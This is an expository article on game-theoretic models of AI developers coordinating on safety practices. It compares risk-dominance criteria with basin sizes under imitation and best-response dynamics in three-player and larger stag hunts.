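# Risk dominance and basin size in AI developers' safety coordination when players imitate one another

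## Safety adoption as a coordination game

In game theory, a coordination game is a situation in which each player does best by doing what enough of the others do. Examples include drivers choosing a side of the road and firms choosing a technical standard. Firms may stay with one standard even if they would all prefer another, because none gains by switching alone. Safety practices can put AI developers in the same position. A developer that spends months testing a model before release falls behind rivals that skip the tests. If the rivals test too, it loses little, and all of them benefit from an industry with fewer accidents. The industry can therefore remain in a state where every developer adopts the practice or in one where none does.

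Which of these outcomes a group of developers reaches depends on both the payoffs and how the developers revise their choices. A developer may work out what pays best given what its rivals are doing, or it may copy a rival that seems to be doing well. Theorists often predict the outcome by risk dominance, a criterion that roughly favours the better bet for a player who does not know what the others will do. They also compare how many starting points lead to each outcome. The two methods always agree when there are two players but can disagree when there are three or more.

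### When adoption is a coordination game

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) say that responsible development includes testing a system's safety and security during development, assessing its social effects before release, and being willing to delay or abandon a project that falls short. This takes money and time, and the delay hurts most where the first company to market gains an edge. They treat the choice to develop responsibly as a yes or no, but acknowledge that companies can invest in safety by degrees, can neglect it without meaning to, and cannot always tell whether a rival is keeping an agreement.

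In this game, n developers in identical positions each choose Safe (adopt a safety practice) or Unsafe (do not adopt it). Teams choose between the same two actions in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), which models a race for AI supremacy. The game is symmetric, meaning that a developer's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many of the other n − 1 developers play Safe.

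A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. The equilibrium is strict if any player who did so would lose. Adoption is a coordination game when all-Safe and all-Unsafe are both strict Nash equilibria. This means that a developer earns more by being Safe when its rivals are all Safe, and more by being Unsafe when they are all Unsafe. The prisoner's dilemma keeps the second condition but reverses the first, so a developer earns more by being Unsafe whatever its rivals choose. All-Unsafe is then the only equilibrium, although every developer would earn more if all were Safe.

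Trust can make Safe the better choice in a coordination game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma. In Askell and colleagues' model of two companies, a company should cooperate if doing so has the higher expected payoff, given the probability it assigns to the other's cooperating. Suppose a company's payoff from Safe is 3 higher than from Unsafe when its rival is Safe, and 1 lower when its rival is Unsafe. The company should then choose Safe if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is greater than 1 in 4, the probability at which the expected gain and loss are equal (3 × 1/4 = 1 × 3/4). A prisoner's dilemma has no such threshold, because Unsafe has the higher payoff even if the rival is certain to be Safe.

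Besides trust, "The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" lists four features of the payoffs that favour cooperation. A larger gain from mutual cooperation and a smaller advantage from exploiting a cooperator both raise the return to Safe when the rival is Safe. Less exposure to a rival's defection and a worse outcome when both defect reduce the loss from being Safe when the rival is not. Only the first two can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, because they can make Safe the better response to a Safe rival. Liability law, regulation and customers who pay less for unsafe products can create that incentive. Repeated interaction can too, because a company that expects retaliation gains less by defecting.

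Whether AI developers are in a coordination game is harder to establish, and may depend on the level of risk. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Racing is the only equilibrium when this risk is low, while pacing, in which the firms slow down to let safety catch up, is the only one when it is high. Both are equilibria at intermediate levels of risk, and only there do the firms have a coordination problem. A one-shot game leaves out how the firms react to each other over time, but there too, having two self-sustaining outcomes is a special case that a coordination model of adoption has to assume.

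### Three developers and the tipping point

In a game with three developers, three payoff differences describe the incentives. Let a be Safe's advantage over Unsafe when both other developers play Safe, b Unsafe's advantage over Safe when exactly one does, and c Unsafe's advantage when neither does. Suppose a share x of a large population of N developers plays Safe, and one developer meets two others at random.

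| Others playing Safe | Probability | Gain from Safe over Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | x² | a |
| 1 | 2x(1 − x) | −b |
| 0 | (1 − x)² | −c |

Multiplying each gain by its probability and adding up gives the gain function, the expected payoff of Safe minus that of Unsafe:

w(x) = ax² − 2bx(1 − x) − c(1 − x)².

Bukowski and Miękisz use this form to classify three-player games in *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games*. Safe has the higher payoff where w is positive. The variable x can also represent the probability that any one rival adopts Safe.

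The game is a coordination game when a and c are both positive, whatever the sign of b. The sign of b shows whether a single Safe partner is enough to make the practice worthwhile, with a negative b meaning that it is. A split group cannot be in equilibrium in either case, because an Unsafe developer with two Safe partners gains a by switching to Safe, and a lone Safe developer gains c by switching to Unsafe.

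There is exactly one share at which the two actions pay the same. To see it, note that w(0) = −c is negative and w(1) = a is positive, so w crosses zero somewhere in between. To show that it crosses only once, divide w(x) = 0 by (1 − x)² and write r for x/(1 − x), the ratio of Safe to Unsafe players:

ar² − 2br − c = 0.

The two roots of this equation multiply to −c/a, which is negative, so one root is positive and the other negative. A ratio of players cannot be negative. That leaves

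r* = (b + √(b² + ac))/a, and x* = r*/(1 + r*).

This x* is the tipping point. Safe has the higher payoff above it, and Unsafe has the higher payoff below it. If the action with the higher payoff spreads, a population that starts above x* ends all-Safe and one that starts below ends all-Unsafe. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to it, so the basin of all-Unsafe has length x* and that of all-Safe has length 1 − x*. The tipping point is also a mixed equilibrium, but it is unstable because any small deviation grows until the population reaches all-Safe or all-Unsafe.

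The tipping point x* depends strongly on the middle payoff b. With a = c = 1, x* is one half when b = 0, about 0.71 when b = 1, and about 0.29 when b = −1.

For groups of any size, Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, give a rule that needs almost no algebra. Let d_k be the gain from Safe when k of the other n − 1 players are Safe. Then

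w(x) = Σ C(n − 1, k) x^k (1 − x)^(n−1−k) d_k, summed from k = 0 to n − 1,

where C(n − 1, k) counts the ways of choosing which k of the others are Safe. List the gains in order, from no other Safe player to all of them, and count how often the sign changes. The number of times w equals zero between 0 and 1 is that count, or falls short of it by an even number. For three players the list is −c, −b, a, which changes sign once whatever b is.

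With four players, there can be two tipping points. Bukowski and Miękisz construct a four-player game whose gain function crosses zero at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. Reversing the sign of every gain makes both all-Safe and all-Unsafe strict equilibria and puts tipping points at 1/4 and 3/4. A population that starts between them settles at an even split. Such a game needs incentives that switch more than once between favoring Safe and favoring Unsafe as adopters join. If each further adopter makes Safe more attractive relative to Unsafe, there is only one tipping point.

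### A stag hunt that needs everyone

The standard story behind these games comes from Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), in a passage reprinted in *Evolutionary games on graphs*. Hunters can take a stag only if each stays at his post, but a man who sees a hare within reach will chase it and care little that his companions lose their prey. In the simplest version for AI developers, Safe gives a payoff of 1 if all n developers adopt it and 0 otherwise, while Unsafe always gives h, a number between 0 and 1. Kamiński, Miękisz and Zaborowski, in *Stochastic stability in three-player games*, have three hunters share a stag worth 6 units when a hare is worth 1. Each hunter's share of the stag is 2, twice the value of a hare, so h = 1/2.

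The word "safe" is easy to misread in this literature. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) and *Group size as selection device* (De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni, 2026) both call hunting the hare the "safe" strategy because its payoff is certain. That strategy corresponds to Unsafe here, since an Unsafe developer skips the practice and receives h whatever its rivals do.

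For three developers, the payoffs give a = 1 − h and b = c = h. The gain function becomes w(x) = x² − h because Safe is beneficial only if both other developers play Safe, which happens with probability x². The tipping point is therefore √h. For n developers, w(x) = x^(n−1) − h, and the tipping point x* is the (n − 1)th root of h. If h = 1/2, the tipping point is a 0.5 probability that each rival adopts Safe when there are two developers, about 0.71 when there are three, and about 0.93 when there are ten.

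Requiring every developer to adopt a practice is a strict condition, but there is a reason for it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends on whichever firm is ahead, so one racing firm is enough to expose both. Other practices may be worthwhile once a fixed number of developers have adopted them, and adoption is then easier in larger groups. De Sinopoli and colleagues give the example of a conversation platform that is worth joining if at least one other person joins. The more people the undecided expect to take part, the more willing they are to subscribe. The growing difficulty for larger groups is therefore specific to games in which a single holdout spoils the result.

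### Payoff, risk and strict dominance

Writers on these games use "dominant" and "dominated" for three different comparisons, sometimes without saying which.

An equilibrium is payoff-dominant, often called "Pareto-dominant" or "efficient", if it gives every player a higher payoff than the other equilibrium does. In the stag hunt, all-Safe is always payoff-dominant because 1 exceeds h. In *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt*, Avramopoulos (2016) calls ending up at the inferior equilibrium a coordination failure. The comparison covers only the developers' own payoffs, so harm to the public counts only to the extent that it affects those payoffs through customers, courts or regulators.

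Risk dominance accounts for uncertainty about what others will do. In a two-player game, an action is risk-dominant if it has the higher expected payoff against an opponent who plays each action with probability one half. In the two-player stag hunt, Safe earns 1/2 on average against such an opponent and Unsafe earns h, so Safe is risk-dominant when h is below 1/2. Van Damme and Carlsson use a bet to show how sharply risk dominance can conflict with payoff dominance. A person who accepts wins $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and loses $90,000 if the stranger declines. This corresponds to h = 0.9 in the stag hunt, so declining is risk-dominant although accepting is payoff-dominant. Van Damme and Carlsson suspect that many people would hesitate to accept even after talking it over with the stranger.

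Strict dominance is a much stronger condition than risk dominance. One action strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do, as Unsafe does in the prisoner's dilemma. Neither action is strictly dominated in a coordination game, because each is the best reply to itself. So when Bukowski and Miękisz write that "risk-dominant strategies may have smaller basins of attraction than dominated ones", they must mean risk-dominated ones, since a strictly dominated action has no basin of attraction.

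Payoff dominance also depends on information that a, b and c do not contain. For example, in the three-player stag hunt with h = 1/2, suppose each developer receives an extra 1, under either action, whenever both its rivals are Unsafe. All-Unsafe then pays 3/2 and all-Safe still pays 1, so the payoff-dominant outcome switches from all-Safe to all-Unsafe. The advantage of one action over the other is unchanged in every situation, and so is the tipping point.

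### What copying might change

A three-developer stag hunt with h = 1/2 shows why the revision rule could matter. Suppose two developers are Safe and one is Unsafe. The Safe developers earn 0 and the Unsafe developer earns 1/2. If the Unsafe developer chooses its best response, it switches to Safe, because it earns 1 when all three are Safe. If developers instead copy whoever earns more, the Unsafe developer stays Unsafe, and a Safe developer revising its choice switches to Unsafe.

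Copying does not always make Safe less likely, though. *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt*, a comparison of learning rules in generalized stag hunts, reports that cultural learning settles on cooperation more often than individual learning, in which players act on their own beliefs. In Kamiński and colleagues' model, where the action that earns more spreads apart from rare random mistakes, the three-hunter game favours the hare in a population of three and the stag in a large enough one.

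In games with more than two players, risk dominance and basin size can predict opposite outcomes. Bukowski and Miękisz give a three-player example with a = 4, b = 1 and c = 3. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's original theory of risk dominance favours Safe in this game, but the tipping point is about 0.54, so Unsafe has the larger basin. If developers copy one another, do they reach the risk-dominant outcome, and does the answer change if there are more than two players or if developers revise their choices by another rule?

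## Risk dominance with two players and with more

Risk dominance has one meaning with two developers. Theorists have extended it to larger groups in several ways, which can select different outcomes for the same payoffs. Whether imitation leads to the risk-dominant outcome in larger groups therefore depends partly on which extension is used.

### Two developers

Suppose a developer with one rival earns the following.

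| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 9 | 1 |
| Unsafe | 5 | 4 |

Safe's payoff is 4 higher than Unsafe's if the rival plays Safe and 3 lower if the rival plays Unsafe. Against a rival that plays each action with probability 1/2, Safe has an average payoff of 5 and Unsafe has 4.5, so Safe is risk-dominant. *Playing it Safe* (2023), a paper about the actions that appeal to risk-averse players, equivalently describes the risk-dominant action as the best choice for at least half of the beliefs a player could hold about the other. Here Safe is best whenever the developer thinks the rival will play Safe with probability above 3/7, which covers 4/7 of the possible beliefs.

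One can also compare what a developer loses by abandoning each equilibrium alone, which is 4 for all-Safe and 3 for all-Unsafe. Harsanyi and Selten multiply the two players' losses, which gives 16 for all-Safe and 9 for all-Unsafe, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. John Nash had used the same product in his theory of bargaining, and van Damme and Carlsson recount that Harsanyi and Selten designed their definition to reproduce his result.

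Despite its name, risk dominance reflects a dislike of risk only if the payoffs already include it. Suppose the payoffs in the table are in millions of dollars, and a developer's utility is the square root of its payoff. If its rival is equally likely to choose either action, Safe is worth (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and Unsafe is worth (√5 + 2)/2, or about 2.12, so Unsafe becomes risk-dominant.

### Harsanyi and Selten's procedure

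*Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021), a review of many-player coordination, says that risk dominance "has no trivial generalisation to multi-agent games". With one rival, even odds fully describe a developer's uncertainty. With two, the developer must also estimate how likely the rivals are to act alike. The review mentions one candidate for a generalisation, 1/2-dominance, which requires a player's equilibrium action to be best whenever the player thinks it at least 50% likely that all the others will follow the equilibrium. In some games neither equilibrium meets this test. With a = 4, b = 5 and c = 3, for example, Safe fails if the remaining 50% is on one rival choosing Safe and the other Unsafe, and Unsafe fails if it is on both choosing Safe.

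Harsanyi and Selten's own procedure determines which of two equilibria risk-dominates the other, except in exact ties. It assumes the players know that the group will end at one of the two equilibria but do not yet know which. An outside observer then tries to predict what each player will do.

The observer assumes that each developer expects its rivals either to all play Safe, with probability z, or to all play Unsafe, with probability 1 − z. With three developers, the expected gain from Safe is za − (1 − z)c, so the developer chooses Safe if z is above c/(a + c). The observer does not know z, treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and treats different developers' values as independent. The observer therefore predicts that each developer plays Safe with probability a/(a + c), independently of the others.

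The developers now take this prediction as their starting belief about one another. Since it describes independent rivals who are each Safe with the same probability, the gain from Safe is the gain function at that probability:

w(a/(a + c)) = (a³ − 2abc − c³)/(a + c)².

Safe is risk-dominant if this is positive, which means that

a³ > 2abc + c³.

Bukowski and Miękisz attribute this condition to Kim's *Equilibrium Selection in n-Person Coordination Games* (1996), and the derivation above confirms it. In the stag hunt that requires everyone to cooperate, a is 1 − h and c is h, so the predicted probability of Safe is 1 − h, as in van Damme and Carlsson's account.

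The final stage resolves a contradiction in the starting belief, under which rivals might choose either action even though every developer that holds this belief prefers the same one. Harsanyi and Selten do this with the tracing procedure, in which players gradually shift weight from the starting belief to what the others would actually do. In a symmetric game, this shift does not change the players' choices. If w(a/(a + c)) is positive, every developer chooses Safe at the outset. Once the weight on actual behaviour has reached λ, the gain from Safe is (1 − λ)w(a/(a + c)) + λa, which is still positive.

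Bukowski and Miękisz's example sets a = 4, b = 1 and c = 3, with the same gain of 4 and loss of 3 as in the two-developer table. The observer predicts Safe with probability 4/7. At that probability, the gain from Safe is 13/49, or about 0.27, so Safe is risk-dominant.

Harsanyi and Selten's full theory, however, puts payoff dominance before risk dominance, although van Damme and Carlsson note that Harsanyi and Selten knew its justification was questionable. The theory would therefore select all-Safe in any game where every developer earns more there, whatever the sign of w(a/(a + c)). When Kim or Bukowski and Miękisz apply the condition a³ > 2abc + c³, they are using only the risk-dominance part of the theory.

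### The average-gain test

Harsanyi and Selten's procedure evaluates the gain function at a single probability. The main alternative averages it over all of them. For three developers, the chances x², 2x(1 − x) and (1 − x)² each average 1/3 as x runs from 0 to 1, so the average of w is (a − b − c)/3. Safe passes this average-gain test if

a > b + c.

For n developers, the average of w is the unweighted average of the gains d_0 to d_(n−1), where d_k is the gain from choosing Safe when k rivals are Safe. A developer that thinks every number of Safe rivals, from none to all, is equally likely would therefore choose the action that passes the test.

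Papers on AI races use "risk-dominant" in this average-gain sense when more than two developers play. The usage comes from evolutionary game theory, which derives the condition from the chance that everyone eventually copies one newcomer's action. A reader who assumes Harsanyi and Selten's definition can draw the wrong conclusion from these papers. With a = 4 and c = 3, the average-gain test selects Safe if b is below 1, while the Harsanyi–Selten test selects it if b is below about 1.54. At b = 1.25, all-Safe is therefore risk-dominant by Harsanyi and Selten's definition, but all-Unsafe is risk-dominant by the one in the AI-race papers.

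Theorists have also arrived at the average-gain test by studying players who are slightly unsure of the payoffs and, separately, by adding up the players' incentives along a path between the equilibria.

#### Slightly uncertain payoffs

In a global game, each player sees the payoffs with a small private error and must consider what the others may have seen. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme developed the idea in *Global games and equilibrium selection* (1993). As *Playing it Safe* summarises their central result, only the risk-dominant equilibrium survives in games with two players and two actions as the errors shrink to zero.

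Van Damme and Carlsson extended the argument to stag hunts with any number of players. In an example with three developers, cooperation succeeds only if all three play Safe, and each developer has its own estimate of h, the payoff from Unsafe. A developer will play Unsafe if its estimate is above 1 and Safe if its estimate is below 0, whatever it expects its rivals to do.

For a developer whose estimate is exactly 1, Safe can pay off only if both rivals have lower estimates, because a rival with an estimate above 1 will not play Safe. As far as the developer knows, its own estimate is equally likely to be the highest, middle or lowest of the three, so the chance that both rivals' estimates are lower is 1/3. Safe is therefore worth at most 1/3, while Unsafe is worth about 1, so the developer plays Unsafe. The same comparison rules out Safe for estimates slightly below 1. This lowers the boundary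 above which nobody plays Safe, and the reasoning repeats at each new boundary until the boundary reaches 1/3.

A similar argument works upwards from 0. A developer at the boundary knows that rivals with lower estimates will be Safe, which makes Safe worth at least 1/3, so it plays Safe if its estimate is below 1/3. The two arguments meet at 1/3, so developers play Safe if they put h below that value and Unsafe if they put it above. The condition a > b + c gives the same boundary when a = 1 − h and b = c = h. With two developers, the chance that the only rival has the lower estimate is 1/2, so the boundary is the familiar h = 1/2.

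In a group of any size, a developer at the boundary believes its estimate is equally likely to have any rank among the group's estimates. It therefore considers every number of Safe rivals equally likely, which is the belief used in the average-gain test. This result does not depend on the size of the errors, so it holds even when the estimates are almost perfectly accurate.

The argument requires each additional Safe rival to make Safe at least as attractive as before. For three developers, this means that b is no greater than c and no less than −a. Without this condition, a developer could not assume that Safe does best when more rivals are Safe. Van Damme and Carlsson also assume that all values of h are equally likely in advance and that the errors are independent and follow the same distribution. With two players, the selection hardly depends on such details, but they left open whether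 this is also true for larger groups.

#### Adding up the incentives

A potential function gives every combination of choices a number P, so that whenever one player switches, P changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. According to van Damme's *Strategic equilibrium* (2002), Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley showed that such a function, where it exists, is unique apart from an added constant. The theorist can therefore select an equilibrium by finding the highest value of P, without making further choices. Bukowski and Miękisz note that every symmetric game with two actions has a potential function.

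For three developers, we can build P by starting at all-Unsafe and switching them to Safe one at a time. The first to switch loses c, the second loses b because it has one Safe rival, and the third gains a.

| Developers playing Safe | P |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −c |
| 2 | −b − c |
| 3 | a − b − c |

All-Safe has a higher potential than all-Unsafe exactly when a > b + c. Neither split group can have the highest potential, because one Safe developer gives a lower P than none and two give a lower P than three. In a game of n developers, the difference in potential between all-Safe and all-Unsafe is the sum of the gains d_0 to d_(n−1), or n times the average of w. The potential therefore leads to the average-gain test, even though it involves no beliefs or uncertainty about payoffs.

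This argument needs no condition on how the attraction of Safe grows with the number of Safe rivals, so it covers games that the global-games argument does not. But it does not explain why developers would end up at the highest point of P. If they switch one at a time and only when it benefits them, P rises at every step. The process can still stop at either equilibrium, because no single developer can raise P by leaving all-Safe or all-Unsafe.

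### Why a third developer breaks the agreement

For two developers, write g for the gain from Safe when the rival is Safe and l for the loss when the rival is Unsafe. The gain function is w(x) = gx − l(1 − x). Its average is (g − l)/2. The potential of all-Safe exceeds that of all-Unsafe by g − l, which fits the statement in *Long-run behavior of games with many players* that with two players and two actions the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger potential. Harsanyi and Selten's observer predicts Safe with probability g/(g + l), where the gain from Safe is

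(g² − l²)/(g + l) = g − l.

All of these have the same sign, so every method selects Safe if g is greater than l. This holds in the table at the start, where g is 4 and l is 3.

When a player has two rivals, the methods imply different things about how the rivals' choices are related. Van Damme and Carlsson trace the methods' disagreement to this difference. Writing out the probabilities that zero, one or two rivals choose Safe makes it visible.

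| Belief about two rivals | None Safe | One Safe | Both Safe | Safe is better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each Safe with probability 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | a > 2b + c |
| Every number equally likely | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | a > b + c |
| Both act alike, with even odds | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | a > c |
| Independent, each Safe with probability a/(a + c) | c²/(a + c)² | 2ac/(a + c)² | a²/(a + c)² | a³ > 2abc + c³ |

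Assuming that rivals choose independently with even odds gives the basin test, which Werner Güth and Brigitte Kalkofen proposed as a selection rule. Güth separately proposed a rule that amounts to expecting the rivals to act alike. Van Damme and Carlsson find his rule counterintuitive because its answer in a stag hunt does not depend on the number of hunters. From the first row of the table to the third, the rivals' choices become more correlated, so a split pair becomes less likely and the payoff b matters less. With only one rival, there is no other rival's choice to correlate with, and all three beliefs reduce to even odds.

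The relation between rivals matters because of the shape of w. With one rival, w is a straight line and depends only on the rival's probability of being Safe, but with two rivals it generally contains a squared term, so the chance that both are Safe counts separately. If every additional Safe rival raises the gain from Safe by the same amount, w is a straight line for three developers too, and all four conditions reduce to a > c. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, give an example of this kind, in which investing yields θ − 1 plus the proportion of other players who invest, and staying out yields zero. Players observe θ with error and invest if their signal is above 1/2, whether they face one other player or a very large population.

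The four conditions can agree even when w is curved. When b is zero, they all reduce to a > c again, because the gain and loss from a split pair of rivals disappear. This covers the three-player unanimity game, in which an action yields a payoff only if everyone chooses it. According to Maruta and Okada (2006), in *Multiple Stochastically Stable Equilibria in Coordination Games*, Harsanyi and Selten treated unanimity games as a benchmark for equilibrium selection. Kim compared selection theories in a wider class, n-player coordination games whose equilibria can be ranked by payoff. Kim found that all the criteria select the risk-dominant equilibrium when there are two players with two actions, but that the criteria are no longer equivalent for larger groups. For three players, Harsanyi and Selten's belief-based method gives the cubic condition above. Kim also studied stochastic evolution,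 in which players adapt to one another and occasionally make mistakes, and found that it selects a unique equilibrium in a single population whose members meet at random. Maruta and Okada report that in unanimity games this is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, which is also the risk-dominant one there.

Outside such special cases, the two senses of "risk-dominant" set different limits on b. Safe passes the average-gain test when b is below a − c, and the Harsanyi–Selten test when b is below (a³ − c³)/(2ac). If a is greater than c, the Harsanyi–Selten limit is at least one and a half times as high, so Safe can pass that test and fail the average-gain test but never the reverse. If c is greater than a, the Harsanyi–Selten test is harder for Safe to pass. The tests differ because the observer's prediction favours whichever action has the larger advantage when everyone takes it.

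The difference can be modest. In the stag hunt that needs all three developers, the Harsanyi–Selten test selects Safe if h is below about 0.38, and the average-gain test selects it if h is below 1/3. With ten developers, the limits are about 0.18 and 0.10. The difference can also vanish. Suppose the industry is very large and the payoff from Safe is 1 once a share s of developers has adopted it and 0 before that. Harsanyi and Selten's observer then expects a share 1 − h to choose Safe, which is enough if h is below 1 − s. A developer that considers every share equally likely puts the chance of success at 1 − s, so it also chooses Safe if h is below 1 − s.

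### Whether the beliefs are reasonable

Harsanyi and Selten's assumption that rivals act in unison makes sense given their premise that the group will settle on one of two equilibria. A developer's rivals will then all do the same thing, though no developer yet knows which. A developer might think this way about an industry agreement that it expects either to hold or to collapse. The next stage is harder to defend, because the developer now treats its rivals as independent. With 100 rivals and a predicted probability of 4/7, it would be almost certain that between 45% and 70% of them will be Safe. A developer that was unsure which of two unanimous outcomes would occur now confidently expects a split industry, which is not an equilibrium. Van Damme and Carlsson call the thought processes in this family of theories "more or less ad hoc", although they find that Harsanyi and Selten's version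 fits intuition better than Güth's.

The average-gain test assumes developers hold a simpler belief, which stays uncertain however many rivals there are. Under this belief, rivals' choices are positively related, so two rivals are both Safe with probability 1/3, compared with 1/4 if each tossed its own coin. That is plausible if developers all respond to a common factor, such as the cost of a type of testing, and none knows whether its own estimate is higher or lower than the rest. Morris and Shin call such beliefs Laplacian, after Pierre-Simon Laplace's suggestion to treat unknown events as equally likely. They present the belief as a shortcut that lets an economist identify the outcome, and do not claim that players reason through the long chain of eliminations.

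The belief that every number of Safe rivals is equally likely is less convincing when developers share public information. Morris and Shin point out that an announcement everyone hears can have a much larger effect than its content would justify, because each player also learns what the others have heard. After a rival publicly commits to a safety practice, a developer has little reason to hold this belief.

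Van Damme and Carlsson also describe a kind of uncertainty that does not select one equilibrium over the other. Suppose that each hunter has a small, independent chance ε of meeting a hare so valuable that he would chase it whatever the others did. The remaining hunters can still keep to the stag as long as (1 − ε)^(n−1) is at least h. With three hunters and a 1% chance each, cooperation can survive for any h up to 0.98, well above the limit of 1/3 from the average-gain test, and everyone chasing hares also remains an equilibrium. In their view, whether to assume common or independent uncertainty must depend on the case. For AI developers, a change in the price of computing power would affect everyone's estimate of what a practice costs, while a lucrative contract with an early deadline might tempt only the company offered it.

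## Replicator dynamics and the size of basins

The tests for risk dominance start from a developer's beliefs about its rivals. A developer that copies others doesn't need such beliefs, because it only has to see what another developer did and how well that developer fared. In a large population, this copying follows a simple equation. The population ends all-Safe or all-Unsafe depending on which side of the tipping point it starts, and the outcome it reaches may not be the risk-dominant one.

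### From copying to the replicator equation

Suppose a share x of a very large population plays Safe. Each developer plays the three-developer game with two others chosen at random. Occasionally, a developer compares its payoff with that of another randomly chosen developer. It copies the other's action only if the other earned more, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. Dividing the difference by D, the largest possible gap between a Safe and an Unsafe payoff, keeps this probability from exceeding 1.

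Write s for the payoff of a Safe developer and u for that of an Unsafe one. The chance that the developer reconsidering is Unsafe and looks at a Safe one is x(1 − x), and it then switches with probability (s − u)/D if s is larger. The chance that a Safe developer looks at an Unsafe one is also x(1 − x), and it switches with probability (u − s)/D if u is larger. Switches to Safe raise x and switches to Unsafe lower it, so payoffs of s and u contribute (s − u)/D to the change in x whichever is larger. The average of s − u over all such pairs is the gain function w(x). If x' is the rate at which x changes, then

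x' = x(1 − x)w(x)/D.

The constant D affects only the speed, and a different unit of time removes it. This leaves the replicator equation:

x' = x(1 − x)w(x).

Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, derives this result for groups of any size. In an earlier proof, players compared their average payoffs from many games and sometimes copied players who had done worse. In Fontanari's model, players compare the results of one game each, so luck affects every comparison. In a large population the luck cancels out, because the chance of copying is proportional to the payoff difference.

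In the three-developer stag hunt with h = 1/2 and x = 0.8, a Safe developer earns 1 with probability 0.64 and 0 otherwise, while an Unsafe developer always earns 1/2. D is also 1/2, so a developer copies anyone it sees doing better. In 16% of revisions, an Unsafe developer looks at a Safe one and switches 64% of the time. In another 16%, a Safe developer looks at an Unsafe one and switches 36% of the time. If each developer reconsiders once per round on average, the share playing Safe initially grows by about 4.5 percentage points per round.

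Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker proposed the equation in 1978 for reproducing populations, in which payoffs stand for numbers of offspring. In their version, each action's share grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the population average. With two actions, Safe's advantage over the average is (1 − x)w(x), which gives the same equation. *Microscopic Foundation of Stochastic Game Dynamical Equations* dates the discovery of the proportional copying rule to 1992.

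The replicator equation can also describe developers who consider only one payoff when deciding whether to imitate. *Mean Dynamics*, a chapter of an online book on agent-based models, derives the equation from two rules of this kind. Under the first, a player copies whomever it meets with a probability that rises in proportion to the other's payoff. Under the second, the probability rises in proportion to how far the player's own payoff falls short of the best possible one.

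Imitation rules that are not proportional can move the tipping point. Suppose developers copy anyone who did even slightly better in the latest game. *Mean Dynamics* gives the equation for two-player games, and the same reasoning extends to the three-developer stag hunt. A Safe developer does better than every Unsafe one if both its partners were Safe, which has probability x², and worse than every Unsafe one otherwise. The share playing Safe therefore grows only if x² is above 1/2, whatever the value of h. If h = 0.1, the tipping point is about 0.32 under the replicator equation but 0.71 under this rule, because a Safe developer that fell short by 0.1 now switches as readily as an Unsafe developer that missed a gain of 0.9. If h = 0.9, the rule helps Safe instead, lowering the tipping point from 0.95 to 0.71. The difference disappears if developers can see the average payoff of each action,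 because the action with the higher average then spreads.

### Why best response has the same basins

Under best response, a developer that reconsiders works out which action has the higher payoff against the current population and takes it. If w(x) is positive, everyone who reconsiders chooses Safe, so x grows at rate 1 − x. If w(x) is negative, everyone who reconsiders chooses Unsafe, so x falls at rate x.

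In the replicator equation, x(1 − x) is positive whenever both actions are present, so x' has the same sign as w(x). Copying and best response therefore both move towards the action with the higher current payoff. Golman and Page (2009), in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules*, describe this as well known for symmetric two-player games with two actions. Their argument depends only on which action has the higher payoff, so it holds for groups of any size. The two processes have the same tipping points and basins, and differ only in speed.

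Proportional copying can be much slower than best response. In the three-developer stag hunt with h = 1/2, the tipping point is about 71% playing Safe. A population that starts at 80% reaches 95% after 1.4 rounds of best response or 2.9 rounds of proportional copying. Starting from 72%, it takes 1.7 or 6.5 rounds, respectively. Copying is slow near the tipping point because the two actions earn almost the same, so developers see little reason to switch. It is also slow when adoption is just beginning, because there are few adopters to copy.

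Many other copying rules share these basins. *On imitation dynamics in potential population games* (Zino, Como and Fagnani, 2017) covers any rule under which, when players of two actions meet, more switch to the action with the higher average payoff than switch the other way. Players need to know only their own action and payoff and those of the player they meet. Under any such rule, the population converges to the set of Nash equilibria if every action is present at the start and the game has a potential function, as every symmetric two-action game does. In a three-developer coordination game, the population therefore ends up all-Safe or all-Unsafe unless it starts exactly at the tipping point.

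This differs from the case in which one Unsafe developer faces two Safe ones in a stag hunt, where best response leads towards Safe and copying leads away from it. In that case, developers copy their direct rivals. An Unsafe developer with two Safe rivals has just spoiled their project, so it never sees them succeed. In a large population, the developer it looks at has almost certainly played in a different group, which may have been all-Safe.

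Copying and best response also match only when there is a single population. Take a two-developer game in which Safe gains 4 against a Safe rival and loses 3 against an Unsafe one, with the industry divided between two countries. Each developer plays against one from the other country but copies only developers in its own. If 10% of developers in the first country start Safe, best response leads to all-Safe when more than about 68% of those in the second country start Safe. Under the replicator equation, that share must be above about 81%. The first country has few Safe developers to copy, so Safe spreads slowly there while developers in the second country are abandoning it. The 81% figure follows from an exact condition for the boundary in games of this kind, given by Hirota (2026) in *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics*.

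### The basin test

In a single population with one tipping point, Safe has the larger basin if x* is below one half, which is the same as w(1/2) being positive. For three developers,

w(1/2) = (a − 2b − c)/4,

so Safe passes the basin test if

a > 2b + c.

This is the condition already found for a developer that expects each rival to toss its own coin.

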